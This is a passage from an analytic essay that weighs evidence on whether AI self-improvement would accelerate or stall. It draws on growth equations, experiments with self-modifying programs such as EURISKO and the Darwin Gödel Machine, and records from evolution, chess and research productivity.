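In Ord's example of how *A* log *A* could arise, *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log *A* because they learn a little from one another's work, so their combined contribution is proportional to *A* log *A*. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had already preferred this form, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord conceded that the zone between exponential growth and growth with a singularity is still narrow in equations of this kind, and that duplicated work or a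 shortage of new ideas could easily push growth out of it. His stronger argument against infinite growth concerned the time each round of improvement takes.

Economists sometimes call exponential growth a knife edge, since *p* would have to be exactly 1. Ord answered that this argument depends mostly on the assumed form of the equation. Someone who assumes *A*^*p* and imagines drawing *p* at random will find anything between exponential and infinite growth vanishingly unlikely. Someone who is also unsure about the form will give some probability to functions such as *A* log *A*. This is a good objection to treating a convenient formula as evidence, but it helps Goetz less than it might seem. *A* log *A* growth is still runaway, so the example adds a possibility between exponential and infinite growth, but not between a stall and a runaway.

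A more basic difficulty is that *p* depends on the scale chosen for *A*. If *A* grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so the same AI has *p* = 1 on one scale and *p* = 0 on the other. In the *Superintelligence 6* discussion, a commenter asked whether a computer that calculates twice as many square roots is twice as smart, or smarter only by a fixed amount if it can now forecast the weather a few days further ahead. Another commenter, on *Why AI may not foom*, called schematic equations of this kind "horrifically bad" and said that even checking their units would show they are meaningless.

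The equations are still meaningful, but *p* needs a stated measure, such as the amount of computing power needed for a fixed task. Some conclusions hold even when the scale changes. For example, Ord pointed out that if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. But an infinite value can still mislead, because a measure can become infinite at an ordinary level of performance. A system's average time between failures becomes infinite if it stops making mistakes on the kind of task being measured.

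### Bursts that end in a plateau

*p* can change as *A* rises, as it did for world population. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the past million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to *p* = 2. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster fitted a similar curve, which became infinite in 2026, according to *1960*, an essay on his forecast.

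The essay argues that even in ideal conditions, a population can at most double each generation. A limit of this kind turns runaway growth into exponential growth at the maximum rate, whatever the exponent was before, so exponential growth can arise without a finely tuned law of returns. The population trend broke down before the limit mattered, and although the curve had fitted a very long stretch of history, that fit could not be used to predict when the trend would end. The blog post *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) attributed the break mostly to falling fertility and cited United Nations projections that showed the old pattern ending long before 2026.

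The same thing happens by construction in the logistic equation. When *A* is far below the ceiling *K*, the effective exponent *p* is close to 1, so progress speeds up almost in proportion to *A*. At half the ceiling, *p* has fallen to 0, and further gains in *A* no longer speed up progress. Above that point *p* is negative, and each gain makes the next one slower.

Runaway growth can end in the same way. Suppose that *A* again starts by doubling once a year, and that *p* starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.1 with each doubling. Growth speeds up for the first five doublings, until a doubling takes about five months. By then *p* has fallen to 1, and doublings take longer from there on. The first ten doublings take 5.8 years, the next five take about 21 years, and the five after that take more than a thousand. Someone who measured *p* during the first few doublings would correctly find runaway growth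 over that period, even though growth later slows.

In 2008, Yudkowsky considered a similar idea, that a self-improving intelligence would make the easy gains first and then stall. He called it a fairy tale to suppose that returns would also diminish in exactly the right places to produce a smooth, gentle rise. He also wondered why the easy gains should run out near the human level and not far above it.

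In the example above, the pace doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If *p* falls by only 0.05 with each doubling, the first ten doublings take 3.6 years instead of 5.8. The height of the burst changes far more, since growth now falls back to one doubling a year after a millionfold rise instead of a thousandfold one. So Yudkowsky's first complaint is weak here, because returns can worsen at quite different speeds and still give a rise lasting several years. His question about where the easy gains run out is a good one, because a small difference in how quickly returns worsen greatly changes where the burst ends.

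Software efficiency must have a ceiling. A commenter on *Why AI may not foom* noted that for a given task on given hardware, some program is the most efficient possible. A program that is already 25 per cent efficient can double its efficiency only twice. Another commenter replied that recompiling a decades-old scientific simulation with modern tools might make it eight times faster at best, while a modern program that solves the same problem by better methods could be about a thousand times faster. The ceiling for one method can be far below the ceiling for the task, so a system might appear to have stalled when a different method would bring further gains.

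This limits what anyone can conclude from measuring *p*. Ord made the point about singularities, which depend on *f*(*A*) at all levels up to infinity, while data cover only a finite range. An exponent above 1 over that range is some evidence for an explosion, and an exponent below 1 is some evidence against it, but neither is conclusive. He also suggested watching how the exponent changes. In the example above, *p* falls from 1.5 to 1.2 over the first three doublings, while growth is still accelerating, so a careful observer might predict the slowdown two doublings before it began.

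## Programs that have rewritten themselves

The growth exponent has to be estimated from data, and the most direct data come from experiments in which programs rewrote themselves. In each experiment, the designers let some parts of the self-improvement loop change and fixed the rest, and much of the outcome depended on which parts they fixed.

The simplest case is the optimizing compiler that Finney mentioned in 2008. A compiler is a program, so it can compile its own source code. Suppose it makes programs run twice as fast and takes ten minutes to compile a large program. After compiling itself, it does the same job in five. Compiling itself again makes it no faster, because the fast compiler applies the same optimizations as the slow one and produces the same file.

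### EURISKO and the Gödel machine

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted a program that would get better at finding improvements. His first attempt, AM, searched for interesting mathematical concepts using hundreds of heuristics, or rules of thumb, that he had written by hand. In *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts*, Lenat (1983) attributed AM's eventual failure to its inability to discover new heuristics. For its successor, EURISKO, he wrote the heuristics in a form the program could modify, so they could be applied to one another as well as to the task.

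EURISKO is best known for winning a tournament of Traveller TCS, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships and send them into battle. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, the program designed ships, simulated a battle, analysed the result, adjusted the fleets and tried again. The next year the organisers changed the rules a week before the tournament, and EURISKO won again with a new fleet based on heuristics it already had. The second win is some evidence that it had learned more than one good design. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, describes applying EURISKO to three-dimensional electronic devices, where three experiments produced some novel designs and design rules.

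Each morning Lenat reviewed EURISKO's overnight work and made the final decision on what to keep, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the tournament win and EURISKO about 40, and said neither could have won alone. If credit for improvements in general had been split the same way, Yudkowsky's *k* would have been about 0.4, and EURISKO would soon have stalled without Lenat.

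Readers of Yudkowsky's posts disagreed about how the project ended. Andrix, going by Yudkowsky's description, thought EURISKO had reached a point where it could no longer improve itself. Another reader understood that it had never given up, and that Lenat had got bored of babysitting it. Both accounts fit a *k* below 1, but they differ on whether more supervision would have produced further gains. Outsiders could not test this because, according to LessWrong, the code did not come out until Lenat's death in 2023. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* also raises doubts about the tournament. It suggests that the choice of fleet nearly decided each battle, so any program able to simulate a great many games might have won.

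Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design, described in *Gödel Machines*, needs no human judge. The program may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The proof starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code and the goal. The program must also prove that it would gain nothing by searching longer for a better rewrite, which let Schmidhuber show that it never gets stuck at a local optimum. Yudkowsky agreed that this was real recursion, from the task up to the design of the thinking algorithms, but he thought the problem was harder than Schmidhuber seemed to believe. The proof requirement is hard to meet because useful changes can rarely be proved useful in advance. For example, whether a new search tool will help an AI write code depends on how the AI behaves with it, and nobody can derive that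 from axioms.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested each rewrite instead of requiring a proof that it would help. Their system starts from a single coding agent, a short Python program that gives a language model a command line and a file editor. The agent can rewrite this program in any way, but it can't change the language model, the search rules or the tests.

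In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few working offspring, but poor scorers can still be picked. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, and the new agent then takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

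The system ran for 80 rounds each on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned, for example, to replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

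The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so much of the money probably went to testing changes rather than making them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one feature removed, which show how much of the gain came from recursion. The Polyglot scores here are for a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
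|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Each edit builds on the best scorer so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Each edit builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The system in the third row is not recursive, because the agent that does the editing never improves. It still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot, about three-fifths in each case. At most the other two-fifths came from agents getting better at editing agents. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck in the search probably doesn't explain the ten-point gap on that benchmark.

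A smaller budget might explain some of the gap, since the non-recursive run on SWE-bench cost only about 10,000 dollars. But Zhang and colleagues report that this run's gains tapered off quickly after the early rounds, which suggests that a larger budget would not have closed the whole gap. They also found that 51 per cent of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent did all the editing. This difference is what one would expect if the later agents were better editors.

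The fourth row suggests that recursion doesn't deserve all the credit for the other results. Those agents edited themselves, but the search always started from the highest scorer, and they ended up no better than the non-recursive version with its full archive. This greedy rule copies SICA, an earlier self-editing agent. The best scorer isn't always the best parent. In the successful SWE-bench run, the winning line of descent got worse at rounds 4 and 56 before improving each time. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore judges an agent by how well all its descendants perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this as a response to a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement. If a higher score doesn't reliably make an agent a better improver, part of each gain doesn't contribute to later improvements.

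Over the 80 rounds, the SWE-bench score rose by an average of less than 0.4 points a round. It ended close to the 51 per cent that OpenHands, the best verified open-source agent built by people, scored with the same model on the same 200 tasks. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would have raised the score further.

### Letting the program change how it improves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions that told o1 how to propose improvements, and no agent could alter them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both the task agent and itself. The underlying model stays frozen, and in the main experiments people still set the tests and the rule for choosing parents.

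The earlier system relied on self-modification being a coding task, so an agent that got better at coding also got better at improving itself. The new experiments also included two tasks where better performance doesn't imply better self-improvement. In one, the agent predicted whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper. In the other, it wrote the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot to move. The table gives median test scores over five runs of 100 rounds each.

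| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Editable meta agent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Frozen meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the rise to 0.710 is less impressive than it looks. Guessing at random between accept and reject would be right about half the time. The version with a frozen meta agent did badly partly because that meta agent was deliberately simple. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is a fairer comparison, and the hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant.

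On coding, the editable version did no better than the older Darwin Gödel Machine, which already had suitable instructions. The editable version's score on the Polyglot sample rose from 14 to 34 per cent in 80 rounds, compared with 14 to 38 for the older system. So on these tasks an editable procedure could replace the human work of adapting the system, but it had no clear advantage over a procedure that people had adapted well.

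Zhang and colleagues also tested more directly whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements. They took hyperagents that had trained on paper review and robotics and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent had 50 rounds to produce a better grader and could not change itself during those rounds. The median gain was zero for the original meta agent and 0.630 for the trained ones. Transferring only the trained meta agent gave 0.620, while transferring only the trained task agent gave 0.100.

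This is the best evidence here that a program can improve its own ability to improve. The starting grader again failed on format, so some of the gain came from fixing an easy problem, but the original meta agent faced the same problem and usually didn't fix it. The trained meta agents had written themselves tools such as a score tracker and a lasting memory. Notes in that memory recorded that one version of the paper reviewer was too harsh and that a later correction had overshot, so the reviewer accepted 94 per cent of papers.

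The gains then levelled off. When trained hyperagents had 200 rounds on the grading task and could keep changing themselves, they reached 0.640, hardly more than the 0.630 that fixed meta agents had reached in 50. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610 in 200 rounds, which was not significantly lower. What the trained hyperagents had learned about improving helped them reach roughly the same level sooner, but did not clearly raise it. Runaway self-improvement should have produced faster gains in the later rounds than in the early ones. Zhang and colleagues wrote that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

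*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), a security paper whose experiments used the published hyperagent code, reports that the code accidentally leaked an answer key. It is unclear whether the leak affected the published scores.

### How much the frozen model explains

All these systems rewrote the harness around a language model, while the model stayed the same. They could not change most of what Yudkowsky calls the cognitive level. That could explain the plateaus, since a harness can only help a model use abilities it already has.

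The Polyglot results fit this explanation well. When Zhang and colleagues replaced o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent, it scored 32.0 per cent on the full benchmark, slightly more than the agent had reached with o3-mini after 80 rounds of self-improvement. Using the evolved harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the score by only about one point.

On SWE-bench the harness mattered far more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, solved 19.0 per cent of the tasks with the starting agent and 59.5 per cent with the evolved one, so the better model did not help there without better tools. The same change of harness raised o3-mini's score from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent. The gains therefore carried over to models that were not used in the search, but they ranged from about 1 point to 40. They also carried over unevenly between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9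 per cent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that evolved there, while the Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blogger's survey of the field, gives further examples of transfer. LIFE-HARNESS evolved its harness on a small, 4-billion-parameter model, and the improvements carried over to seventeen other models. Most of the failures it corrected were errors such as badly formed tool calls rather than faulty reasoning, which helps explain the wide transfer. HarnessX, a similar system, gained most where the model was weakest, although its developers measured this on the same tasks they used for the search. If that pattern is general, harness improvements will be worth less as models improve, but the SWE-bench results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet are a counterexample.

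Another system in the survey, SIA, offers a more direct test of whether a frozen model limits improvement, because it can either rewrite its harness or train the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. On a task of classifying Chinese legal texts, harness changes alone raised the score no higher than 50 per cent, and training the weights raised it to 70, so the frozen model was clearly part of the limit on that task. But SIA's developers also scored it on the tasks it had trained on, so some of the extra 20 points may not carry over to new tasks.

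The frozen model is only part of the explanation. In the mathematics experiment, hyperagents that started with a human-designed grader raised its score from 0.670 to 0.700 in 200 rounds, while those that started with their own agents reached only 0.640. The difference is small and the results are noisy, but it suggests that the search had stopped short of what the model could do. The greedy version of the Darwin Gödel Machine also stopped short, ending ten points below the full system on SWE-bench with the same model.

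The loop also hardly starts when the model is below a minimum level of ability. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 because, in preliminary tests, three openly available models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced only empty or broken edits when they ran the hyperagent code. Besides getting the loop started, a better model may raise the level at which it stops.

### Loops that change how models train

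The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a much simpler system, autoresearch, in which an AI agent edits a single file, the script that trains a small language model. The script then runs for five minutes, and the system keeps the change only if one measure of the trained model's performance improves. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the system kept about 20 of roughly 700 changes, and that together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11 per cent. The improvements also worked on a model twice as deep.

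At five minutes each, 700 attempts take about 58 hours of training. One attempt in 35 succeeded, and if the gains multiplied, the average success cut the training time by about 0.6 per cent. This research is useful and takes little compute, but the small model that improved was not the model proposing the changes. Autoresearch therefore tests whether AI can carry out one step of the loop, but not how much that step would speed up the next.

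Larger steps are harder for AI agents to complete. The same survey describes the Meta-Agent Challenge, in which AI systems had a day to build a working agent from scratch. Only 5 of 39 configurations beat a human engineer's baseline, and the same prompt could produce a working agent on one run and a broken one on the next. In PostTrainBench, agents had to turn a partly trained language model into a finished one. On average, their models did much worse than the developers' own versions, but the agents beat human experts on one subtask with a clear-cut score.

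AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for optimising algorithms, improved the training of Gemini, the model family it runs on. It sped up a routine for multiplying large matrices, which Gemini's training uses constantly. DeepMind reported in 2025 that the routine ran 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Unlike autoresearch's gains, this one reached the successors of the model that found it. But if training took 90 days, the next Gemini would be ready less than a day sooner, and faster training would not in itself make that model better at finding the next improvement. The time or computing power saved could go into training a better model, but a 1 per cent saving would make little difference.

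## Returns to intelligence in evolution, chess and science

The experiments with self-modifying programs ran for weeks at most, too briefly to show how returns change over many rounds. Evolution, chess and science have much longer records, and both sides of the argument have used them. None of these records includes an improver that redesigned its own mind, as an AI might, so anyone who applies them to AI has to explain what difference that would make.

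### Brains under natural selection

Yudkowsky argued most fully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that if each improvement to the brain had been much harder to find than the last, human ancestors should have become smarter more and more slowly. He saw no sign of this in the fossils. Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*, and then about 1.8 million to reach modern humans. He admitted that nobody can read intelligence directly from fossils, but judging by brain size, tools and campfires, progress seemed to him steady or slightly accelerating.

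The gains also did not require enormous brains. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. This counts against the idea that each modest gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

Yudkowsky also treated the growth of the brain as evidence about returns. The human brain uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with less energy. If extra thinking is worth little, evolution should shrink the brain and use the energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used. But Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky conceded that the returns may have levelled off in recent evolutionary history.

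Selection on brains may also have become much stronger as human ancestors came to compete by outwitting one another. Steady progress could then hide diminishing returns, because each step would have taken more selection than the last. Yudkowsky answered, using a result from population genetics, that brain evolution would have almost stopped if the benefit of each new mutation had fallen steeply. A mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of size *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread. With a 3 per cent advantage and 500,000 individuals, that is about 875 generations. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, the mutation is ten times less likely to spread and takes ten times as long.

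This limits how far the benefit to fitness can have fallen, but a tiny gain in intelligence can bring a large gain in fitness, for example if everyone prefers the mate who seems cleverest. Yudkowsky accepted this exception, but thought it took a strained reading of the record to find diminishing returns.

Even if he read the record correctly, it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. Suppose ability is proportional to *Q*^*n*, where *Q* is the total amount of selection so far. Under constant selection, ability rises linearly if *n* is 1 and accelerates if *n* is larger. If the mind instead improves itself, *Q* accumulates at a rate proportional to ability, and the growth exponent *p* is 2 − 1/*n*. Ability then grows faster than exponentially at *n* = 1.5 (*p* ≈ 1.33), exponentially at *n* = 1 (*p* = 1), and linearly at *n* = 0.5 (*p* = 0).

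Yudkowsky thought that stronger selection could explain all of the apparent acceleration, which would leave the exponent *n* at about 1. That value is decent evidence against an early stall, but it is on the boundary between slowing and runaway growth. A self-improving AI might do better than this calculation suggests if it could also add hardware or run more copies of itself as it improved.

Part of the human advantage may also have been a one-time gain. People share knowledge through speech and writing, and they far outnumber chimpanzees. A brain slightly better than an ape's may have helped enormously because it let its owner join a culture, and the next improvement need not help nearly as much. Yudkowsky replied that humans may have realized only a small part of this gain. People need years of schooling to pass on skills that AIs could copy directly, and the printing press brought large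 gains long after writing did. He admitted that claims about one-time gains are hard to confirm or refute from growth records. This seriously weakens his argument, because his most impressive examples, such as the Moon landing, depended on accumulated knowledge as well as better brains.

### From blind search to deliberate design

In 2008 Yudkowsky acknowledged a loophole in his own argument, which was that deliberate design might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution did not. He answered in 2013 that engineers should find any given step easier than natural selection does. Evolution has to reach every design through small changes that are each useful at the time. It has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, apart from molecular ones, because useful intermediate forms are rare. Engineers can imagine the whole wheel and correct its faults before building it.

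This comparison limits how hard each step can be for engineers, but it doesn't determine which steps they will find hardest. Engineers might find the early steps far easier than evolution did and the later ones only slightly easier, so their progress could slow where evolution's did not. Yudkowsky considered a case in which they take 80 years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and another 90 to match modern humans. He said this would astonish him, because anyone who could build the *Homo erectus* AI would already have nearly all the parts of a human brain.

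That argument assumes that AI developers follow something like evolution's route, and they haven't. Language models learned to write working code from human text and practice problems, without first matching an ape's ability to move through a forest. Yudkowsky allowed for this kind of case. If the last step turned out to be slow, he would guess that engineers had reached *Homo erectus* performance by a method that didn't carry over to what modern humans can do, as had already happened with chess programs. So the short time evolution took between apes and humans is weak evidence about today's systems, and even weaker evidence about abilities beyond the human level, where evolution provides no examples. Yudkowsky again saw no reason why the difficulty should rise sharply just past the human level, which is a reasonable default assumption that hasn't been tested by measurement.

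Evolution may also have been luckier than it looks, because people can only live on a planet where intelligence evolved. Yudkowsky gave the example of lockpickers with five hours to open five locks, each of which takes much longer than that on average. The few who succeed spend about as long on a lock that usually takes ten hours as on one that usually takes a hundred, so it is hard to tell from their times which locks were hard. But steps this hard should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life, and the step from *Australopithecus* to modern humans, which took only a few million years, was too quick to be one of them. Yudkowsky concluded that luck of this kind might hide a barrier early in evolution, but probably not one between mice and humans.

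### Steady gains from exponential effort in chess

Chess offers better data because players have ratings. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 per cent of the time. Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in a 2018 post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy that the ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power grew exponentially and algorithms improved at a similar pace.

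Felten asked what would happen if exponential gains in a machine's intelligence brought only linear gains in its ability to design other machines. Intelligence *I* would then grow according to d*I*/d*t* = log *I*, and after a long time *T* it would be roughly *T* log *T*, which grows only slightly faster than a straight line. He found this very plausible from his study of computational complexity theory, which deals with how much more a computer can do with more resources, but he didn't claim to have proved it.

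These logarithmic returns diminish much less sharply than Goetz's, under which an AI's intelligence rose only from 1 to about 9 in 1,000 units of time. Under Felten's equation, an AI that starts at 2 improves steadily but without runaway growth, reaching about 7,800 after 1,000 units and about 17,200 after 2,000.

Yudkowsky explained the chess pattern in 2008 in reply to Vassar, who had remarked that human players seem to gain rating steadily with practice, while programs need exponentially faster computers to do the same. A program that searches every line of play must examine many times more positions for each further move ahead. If each position offers 30 legal moves, a computer a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further, one by each player. Ignoring unpromising lines helps, but the number of positions still grows exponentially. Yudkowsky thought that people avoid this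 problem by learning regularities in the game, so they keep improving steadily with practice. If he was right, the record of chess programs is too pessimistic a guide to the progress of an AI that learns as people do.

Neither man gave data on human practice, and machine learning has diminishing returns too. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points to scaling laws, the measured relations between a model's error and the data and computing power used to train it. The error falls as a power of these inputs, so each further cut of the same percentage requires multiplying the inputs by the same factor. Thorstad also cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found linear gains from exponentially growing computing power in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

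The straight line in chess depends partly on how Elo ratings work. Ignoring draws, a 100-point lead means odds of winning of about 1.8 to 1, and a 400-point lead means 10 to 1. If a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Felten also counted better algorithms as an input, whereas in self-improvement they are what the AI is trying to produce. His argument shows that improvement need not be explosive, but the chess data don't measure how quickly a more intelligent machine gets better at designing machines.

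### Ideas that get harder to find

Goetz cited Rescher on logarithmic returns and gave chipmaking as one example. He recalled that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took exponentially growing investment, and he expected the money to run out before the science did. Vassar replied that output had doubled faster than investment, so returns measured in transistors were increasing.

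The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors later measured the trend in a 2020 paper. As Thorstad reports, they found that research productivity in semiconductors, measured as percentage growth per unit of research effort, fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years, so maintaining that pace took about eighteen times as much research at the end of the period as at the start.

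Vassar's claim is compatible with this. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years, far more than the amount of research did. Each unit of research added many more transistors than before, but increased the total by a smaller percentage.

Thorstad gives similar examples from agricultural and drug research. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries' spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 per cent after inflation, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent, according to Alston and colleagues. On those figures, yield growth per dollar of research roughly halved. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where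 people catch the easiest fish first.

Yudkowsky suspected that much of the slowdown came from how people work together. He thought that science had advanced about as much from 1970 to 2010 as from 1930 to 1970, despite having far more scientists, though he admitted he knew most fields only from a distance. Some discoveries have to wait for others, so extra people can't always speed things up. People also pool their thinking badly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat an internet team that chose its moves by vote, with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move. Yudkowsky argued that the team could have done better if it had been able to copy its best player's skill into everyone else, as AIs might. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum during the game, which weakens the example.

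If Yudkowsky is right, some of the measured fall in productivity comes from overcrowded fields rather than a shortage of good ideas. A smarter or faster researcher could avoid part of that problem, but thousands of AI copies working in parallel might recreate it.

### When the researchers improve too

Falling productivity doesn't rule out runaway growth, because the amount of research can rise at the same time. The chip figures show how large a rise would be needed. Suppose the percentage growth rate of transistor counts is proportional to research effort divided by *A*^*b*, where *A* is the number of transistors on a chip. If *A* rises three-million-fold and keeping the same growth rate then takes eighteen times the effort, *b* is ln 18/ln 3,000,000, or about 0.19. Each doubling of *A* therefore raises the effort needed to keep the same growth rate by about 14 per cent.

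Companies met that rising demand with more people and money. If each doubling had itself raised the effective amount of research by more than 14 per cent, growth would have accelerated even while productivity kept falling. If each doubling had also doubled that amount, the growth exponent *p* would have been about 1.8. But research here includes laboratories and equipment as well as thought, and faster chips can't increase all of these. Doing the same calculation for AI software requires a separate estimate of how quickly ideas run out.

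In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment about the extent to which better computers speed up their own improvement when people still do the thinking. He asked how much more slowly Intel's engineers in 2008 would produce the next generation of chips if they could use only computers from 1998, and how much faster they would work with computers from 2018, in sealed boxes that revealed none of 2018's technology. He didn't work at Intel and didn't know the answers. An AI that does the thinking itself should gain more from a faster computer than an engineer who only uses one.

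Thorstad replies that easy ideas run out no matter who does the research. AI researchers might cope better with the growing amount of knowledge in each field, but they would still have to make the harder discoveries. He is right, and he notes that many models of explosive growth already include diminishing research productivity. Those models can still produce an explosion because better AI adds to the research effort. A forecast therefore needs to estimate both how quickly good ideas run out and how much additional research each improvement makes possible.

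### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on, each generation multiplies intelligence by 1.1. Chalmers thought the gains might even grow from one generation to the next. As evidence, he cited the relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing, a pioneer of computing, and an average person, which he thought was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. He also called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his thesis.

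Thorstad objects that the Turing example comes from a single moment early in computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay proportional over many rounds. He also points out that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that Turing's own machines could design anything. Both objections seem correct, and together they greatly weaken the argument from Turing.

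Self-improvement can still raise intelligence greatly even if the thesis is false. Suppose the first generation gains 10 per cent and each later gain is 90 per cent as large as the one before. Intelligence then levels off at about 2.7 times its starting value. If each gain is instead 99 per cent as large as the last, it levels off at about 17,000 times. Thorstad warns that even slightly diminishing returns add up over many cycles, and they eventually stop growth in both cases. But whether growth stops before or after an enormous rise depends on the ratio between successive gains, and his examples from chips, crops and drugs don't establish that ratio for AI.

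Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He asks defenders of an intelligence explosion to name a measure on which intelligence does grow in proportion to hardware. But self-improvement could speed up even without such a measure, because twice as much hardware can run twice as many AI researchers of the same intelligence. Doubling their number may less than double their progress, however.

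### Limits that no intelligence can pass

Some limits hold however intelligent the designer is. Shannon's theorem gives the highest error-free rate of a noisy channel as *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*), where *B* is the bandwidth and *S*/*N* is the signal-to-noise ratio. A channel one megahertz wide, with a signal a thousand times as strong as the noise, can carry at most about 10 million bits a second. Making the signal another thousand times stronger only doubles this rate. Engineers already have codes that come close to the limit, so even a superintelligence could get little more out of the same channel.

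The reader who raised Shannon's theorem in 2008 also cited the philosopher Kevin Kelly's work on what nobody could learn by induction, even with unlimited time. Similar results in computer science show that no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, and that no general method can find the most efficient program for every problem. These results rule out perfect self-improvement, but they don't prevent an AI from finding a faster program for a particular task. The same limits apply to people, who have still made plenty of progress.

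Physics limits hardware too. Thorstad notes that the best circuits use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes it hard to power them without overheating. These limits can end progress with one kind of chip without limiting every kind of computer. He also suggests that software may have little room left to improve, because people have long worked on search methods and neural networks.

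Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect that the limits that matter lie far above human ability. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so a one-second thought can contain at most about a hundred steps in sequence, while a computer can carry out billions. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He also argued that although a person with enough time could in principle simulate any computer on paper, this doesn't mean humans can understand anything a mind could understand. An immortal mouse could perhaps do the same, he argued, and it still wouldn't understand algebra.

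The room for improvement beyond human ability differs between tasks. The best chess programs are now far stronger than any human champion, while human radio engineers came close to Shannon's limit, the maximum rate at which data can be sent reliably over a noisy channel. Nobody knows how much room is left to improve the algorithms that train AI models.

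## Whether ideas run out in AI software research

AI software could almost stop improving long before it reached any ceiling, if each further improvement took too much research to find. Most current models of this problem start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe the growth of technology:

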